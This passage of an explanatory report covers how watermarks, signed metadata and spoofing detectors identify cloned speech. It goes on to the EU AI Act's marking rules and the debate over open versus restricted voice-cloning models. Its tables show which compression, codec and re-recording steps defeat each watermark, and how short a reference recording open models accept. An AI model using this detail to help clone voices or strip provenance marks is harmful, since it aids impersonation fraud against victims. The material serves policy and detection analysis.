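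Suppose each change is 2% of the typical height of the sound wave. Over four seconds, which is 64,000 numbers, chance shifts the average by about 1/√64,000, or 0.4%, so the watermark is about five times the chance variation. With a threshold at four times the chance variation, the detector would flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked clips and catch about 86% of marked ones. If compression halves the watermark's strength, the detector catches only about 7%, and it would need a clip four times as long to get back to 86%. A moderate loss of signal can therefore make the detector miss most marked clips, especially if they contain only a few panicked words.

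Newer systems replace the fixed list with neural networks. In AudioSeal, from Meta, one network shapes the watermark to fit the speech and another learns to detect it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that AudioSeal's training puts the watermark mainly at low frequencies, where speech has the most energy and best hides the watermark. WavMark, another system, uses higher frequencies. When only sound below 1,500 hertz remained, detection accuracy was 1.0 for AudioSeal and 0.7 for WavMark. When only sound above 1,500 hertz remained, the results were reversed. The low-frequency version of the speech also had the better quality score, so a recording still good enough to deceive someone is more likely to keep AudioSeal's watermark than WavMark's.

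A developer can also add the watermark while the model generates speech. Many models build speech from a series of codes, choosing each from several likely candidates. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a method that slightly shifts the odds of these choices. A detector can't identify the watermark from any single choice, but it can recognize the pattern over a whole clip.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and spoofing detectors

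Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that can state which company's tool made the file and when. A digital signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the record. The metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but converting the file may delete it, and a phone call does not transmit it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore recommends using both, so that the watermark can remain when the metadata is lost.

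A spoofing detector needs no cooperation from the developer of the voice model, but it has to identify synthetic speech from unintended traces, which vary between generators.

| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Spoofing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the evidence | In the sound | Attached to the file | In the sound |
| Needs the model developer's cooperation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meaning of a positive result | The clip contains a known system's signal | A named company signed the record | The clip resembles synthetic speech |
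| Common cause of failure | Heavy compression or re-recording | File conversion or playback | Unfamiliar generators and channels |

A watermark detector looks for a known signal, so it can have a very low false alarm rate. Its developer can set the threshold using ordinary unmarked speech, which is plentiful, without having to anticipate every future voice model.

### What survives compression, phone calls and re-recording

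Ordinary compression does little harm to current watermarks, but neural compression can destroy them. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares its own system, DeltaMark, with AudioSeal and WavMark. The table shows the share of marked clips that each detector still recognized. None of the three systems was trained on DAC or TiCodec, which are both neural codecs.

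| Compression | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, highest quality tested | 99.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, lowest quality tested | 96.5% | 55.2% | 0% |
| TiCodec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

DeltaMark wrongly flagged up to 1% of unmarked clips, and the other two flagged none. A neural codec rebuilds speech from a compact description, which has little room for details listeners can't hear, such as a watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) likewise reports that AudioSeal and WavMark hold up well under ordinary processing but degrade severely under neural codecs.

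Some watermarks also carry a short message, such as an identifier for the model. The message is easier to lose than the watermark. At DAC's lowest quality, DeltaMark's detector recognized 96.5% of the marked clips but recovered the whole message from only 56.5%.

Placing the watermark in the model's choices of codes may make it more durable. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* reports tests in which marked speech passed eight times through a low-bitrate codec other than the model's own. The detector still caught more than half of the clips in 12 of 14 combinations of model and codec.

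How reliably a watermark can be detected after a phone call depends heavily on the codec. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a watermark designed to protect smartphone users from voice scams. On clean sound, its detector caught 93% of marked clips and flagged 1% of unmarked ones. It caught 98% of marked clips after G.711, a standard telephone codec. Many internet calls use the Opus codec. After Opus compression at 48 kilobits per second, the detector caught only 8% of marked clips and flagged 50% of unmarked ones. Internet calls at lower bitrates may be harder still, and *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) used Opus at 1 to 31 kilobits per second to simulate internet calls.

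Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again defeated most of the watermarks in *SoK* (2025). The table gives the probability of detection at three distances between loudspeaker and microphone:

| Watermark | 0.5 metres | 2.5 metres | 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 9.0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| AudioSeal | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| audiowmark | 0% | 0% | 0% |

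WavMark did best at close range here but failed completely on DAC, so a high survival rate in one test is weak evidence that a watermark will survive another. A cloned voice in a scam may go through several of these steps in a row.

### OpenAI's watermark and what a missing one means

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from GPT-Live, in ChatGPT and through the API, now included Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. Anyone can check a file for the watermark with OpenAI's public tool, and organizations can build the same check into their own software for clips of up to 60 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the service for organizations checks audio only for SynthID and not for signed metadata, which it looks for only in images.

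OpenAI's documentation says that SynthID "may survive some transformations" but gives no survival rates for audio, and none of the results above are for SynthID. GPT-Live speaks in preset or invented voices unless an approved customer supplies a real person's voice. The watermark is therefore more useful for identifying generic synthetic speech, such as a fake lawyer's, than for stopping someone from imitating a particular executive.

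Other companies are adopting SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners besides OpenAI. ElevenLabs is the most relevant to impersonation because it sells voice cloning, although the partnership alone doesn't show that all of its cloned voices carry the watermark.

A missing watermark does not prove that speech is genuine. OpenAI warns that a clip without a detectable signal may still come from its models if the signal has degraded or the clip predates the watermark. The clip may also come from another company's model, which OpenAI's tool doesn't cover.

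Suppose people submit 1,000 suspicious clips to a watermark detector, and 100 of them are clones. If a fifth of the clones come from services whose watermark the detector can read, and half of those watermarks are still intact, it finds 10 clones. The other 990 clips include 90 clones, so a clip that isn't flagged still has a 9.1% chance of being a clone, compared with 10% before the test. A relative or a bank clerk would be seriously mistaken to take "not detected" as reassurance.

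A detected watermark is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't identify the person who made the clip. It can point investigators to a company that may have account records. The victim would first need a recording of the call, and many victims don't have one.

### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to provide a means of detection. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

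The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that realistic speech "in a specific person's voice" needs a mark. They exempt assistive technology that only turns a disabled person's own input into speech, including in a custom synthetic voice. Unrecorded live content may also be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is synthetic. A scam call doesn't meet the second condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

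People who use these systems professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. This duty doesn't cover deepfakes made for purely personal purposes, but the provider of the tool must still mark the output. Fraudsters will ignore the disclosure rule, so the provider's mark matters more.

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. For audio, the code generally requires both an inaudible watermark and, where the file format supports it, signed metadata. Together they should survive compression, pitch changes, and playback and re-recording, as far as this is technically feasible. The results in *SoK* suggest that many existing watermarks would fail the re-recording requirement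 without that qualification.

Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. Someone with a suspicious clip would then not have to try each company's tool in turn. Bontcheva and colleagues leave detection that does not rely on marks optional because they consider the technology too immature to meet the law's requirements.

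Article 50 applies to open-source systems, but the European Commission distinguishes a complete system from a model that others can build into one. A company that turns a model into a voice app must mark the app's output, but a developer who publishes only the model does not have to. The Commission still encourages model developers to add marking, though someone who runs the model privately to commit fraud is unlikely to mark its output.

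### Open models that clone voices

Many cloning models have open weights. Jin and colleagues tested 18 of them, and Spokes Wiki's *Voice cloning*, an undated reference page, lists Chatterbox, CosyVoice 2, IndexTTS-2 and Fish Audio S2 Pro, among others. IndexTTS-2 can control emotion separately from the sound of the voice, so a clone made from a calm recording doesn't have to sound calm.

Developers' instructions for four open models suggest these reference recordings:

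| Model | Developer | Suggested length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba | 3 seconds |
| Chatterbox | Resemble AI | About 10 seconds |
| F5-TTS | Academic researchers | Under 12 seconds |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Fish Audio | 10 to 30 seconds |

These figures are what the software accepts or works well with, and they don't measure how convincing the clone will be. Still, an ordinary voicemail greeting is long enough to meet most of them.

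Few safeguards survive the download:

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Customer approval and usage records | The developer no longer has them |
| Consent checks, blocked voices and text filters | They work only if the user chooses to run them |
| A watermark added during or after generation | It depends on the user running that step |
| Licence terms | They still apply, but are hard to enforce against an anonymous user |
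| A missing cloning component | It stays missing until someone builds a replacement |

Resemble AI's hosted service required a live recording when Consumer Reports tested it, but the company's open model, Chatterbox, accepts any audio file. The published Chatterbox software adds a watermark to its output. The watermark offers little protection against someone who sets out to deceive, but it helps identify clips from users who leave it in place, including honest users whose clips later circulate without context.

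Watermarking through the model's choice of codes has the same weakness. The method in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whoever runs the model can decide whether to apply it. A watermark trained into the parameters would be included in every copy of them, but further training might weaken it.

### Models that developers withheld or limited

Some developers have withheld voice-cloning models because of the risk of impersonation. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from two seconds of speech. It published a paper but not the model or its code, citing potential misuse. In 2024 Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model in a product or give the public access. Microsoft now sells voice cloning through MAI-Voice-2.

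Withdrawing a model after release is much less effective. In August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates speech for long conversations between several speakers. In September, the company removed the text-to-speech code from its public repository, saying it had found uses inconsistent with the model's intended purpose. People who had already downloaded the software could keep using and sharing it.

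A developer can also publish a model that produces good speech but doesn't clone voices. The Spokes Wiki gives the example of Kokoro, which has only preset voices and, at about 82 million parameters, is small enough to run on modest computers. The wiki attributes the lack of cloning to the model's small size, so it isn't evidence that the developer was worried about impersonation.

In 2025, ByteDance published the speech generator for MegaTTS 3 but, citing security, withheld the encoder that converts a new recording into the form the generator needs. Users could submit a recording for ByteDance to check and convert. This let ByteDance check for consent even though most of the model was public, but the protection would fail if someone trained a substitute encoder.

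### Whether open models make restrictions pointless

Restrictions on hosted models can help even if, as critics often object, a fraudster whom one company turns away can download another company's model. The restrictions would be useless only if almost everyone who was turned away switched and the substitute worked about as well.

How many impersonators a hosted service stops by turning them away depends on how many can use an open model instead. If it turns away 100 people and 90 of them manage to use an open model, the restriction still stops 10. None of the studies described so far measured this share, and it probably differs greatly between angry former partners and organized groups like the one alleged in the New York case.

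The objection is strongest on quality. In Jin and colleagues' tests, detectors performed worst on Qwen3-TTS. Players in Müller and Choong's game found clips from commercial services only slightly harder to spot than clips from models that work like language models. For a short recorded message, a fraudster may lose little quality by using a free model.

The ease of using hosted services matters more. The voice clone in the Biden robocalls came from ElevenLabs, a hosted service, although the open model YourTTS had been free to download since 2022. This one case shows that people don't always choose an open model when one exists, but not how many would give up without a hosted service. Hosted services lose some of their advantage if someone puts an open model behind a simple website with no consent check. But such a website is a product with an operator, so laws on marking and impersonation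 can be applied to it more easily than to a private user.

Hosted models may also be more useful than open ones for impersonating people on live calls. GPT-Live can listen, answer and react to interruptions by itself. If it accepted any reference recording, one person could run many calls at once in other people's voices. Doing this with open models would require combining several programs without creating long pauses. Restricting the voices a hosted conversational model can use therefore blocks a capability that a free text-to-speech model doesn't provide. The restriction does less against a fraudster who is willing to speak on the call, since free voice-conversion software can change the voice on a single call.

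The comparison also depends on language, because open models tend to work best in languages with plenty of training data. In a smaller language, a restricted hosted model may be the only convincing option. Its restrictions can quickly stop offering protection once someone trains an open model further on that language, as Saygili and colleagues did with Turkish speech.

Restrictions on hosted services also preserve evidence. ElevenLabs was able to suspend the account behind the Biden clone. A hosted provider may have payment details, uploaded recordings and a watermark that it can connect to a clip, whereas the developer of a model run on a private computer has none of these. Even a dishonest customer who passes a consent check is more likely to be caught than someone who works offline.

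Finally, withholding a model can delay the spread of its capabilities. F5-TTS, an open model that learns partly as Voicebox did, by filling in missing stretches of speech, appeared in October 2024, about 16 months after Meta withheld Voicebox. That is a rough upper estimate of the delay, because other open cloning models appeared in between and Meta's paper explained its method. During those months, US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. But many banks still offered voice login in 2026, so a delay helps only if others use it to prepare.

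Open models have benefits even if restrictions can be effective. A patient can run an open model at home without sending recordings to a company, and can keep using a cloned voice if the company closes. Communities can adapt a model to a language that commercial services ignore. Researchers can generate the large, varied collections needed to train detectors, and can test models without the developer's permission. Hong and colleagues' study of speaker verification, for example, relied on freely available cloning systems.

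A developer could provide some of these benefits without publishing a cloning function. It could give detector researchers a large supply of watermarked and unwatermarked clips, or release a model with preset voices for screen readers and audiobooks. Neither would help a patient who wants to speak in their own voice. That patient needs either an open cloning model or a hosted service with a workable exception to its consent check, so the case for withholding the weights is weaker where no such service exists.
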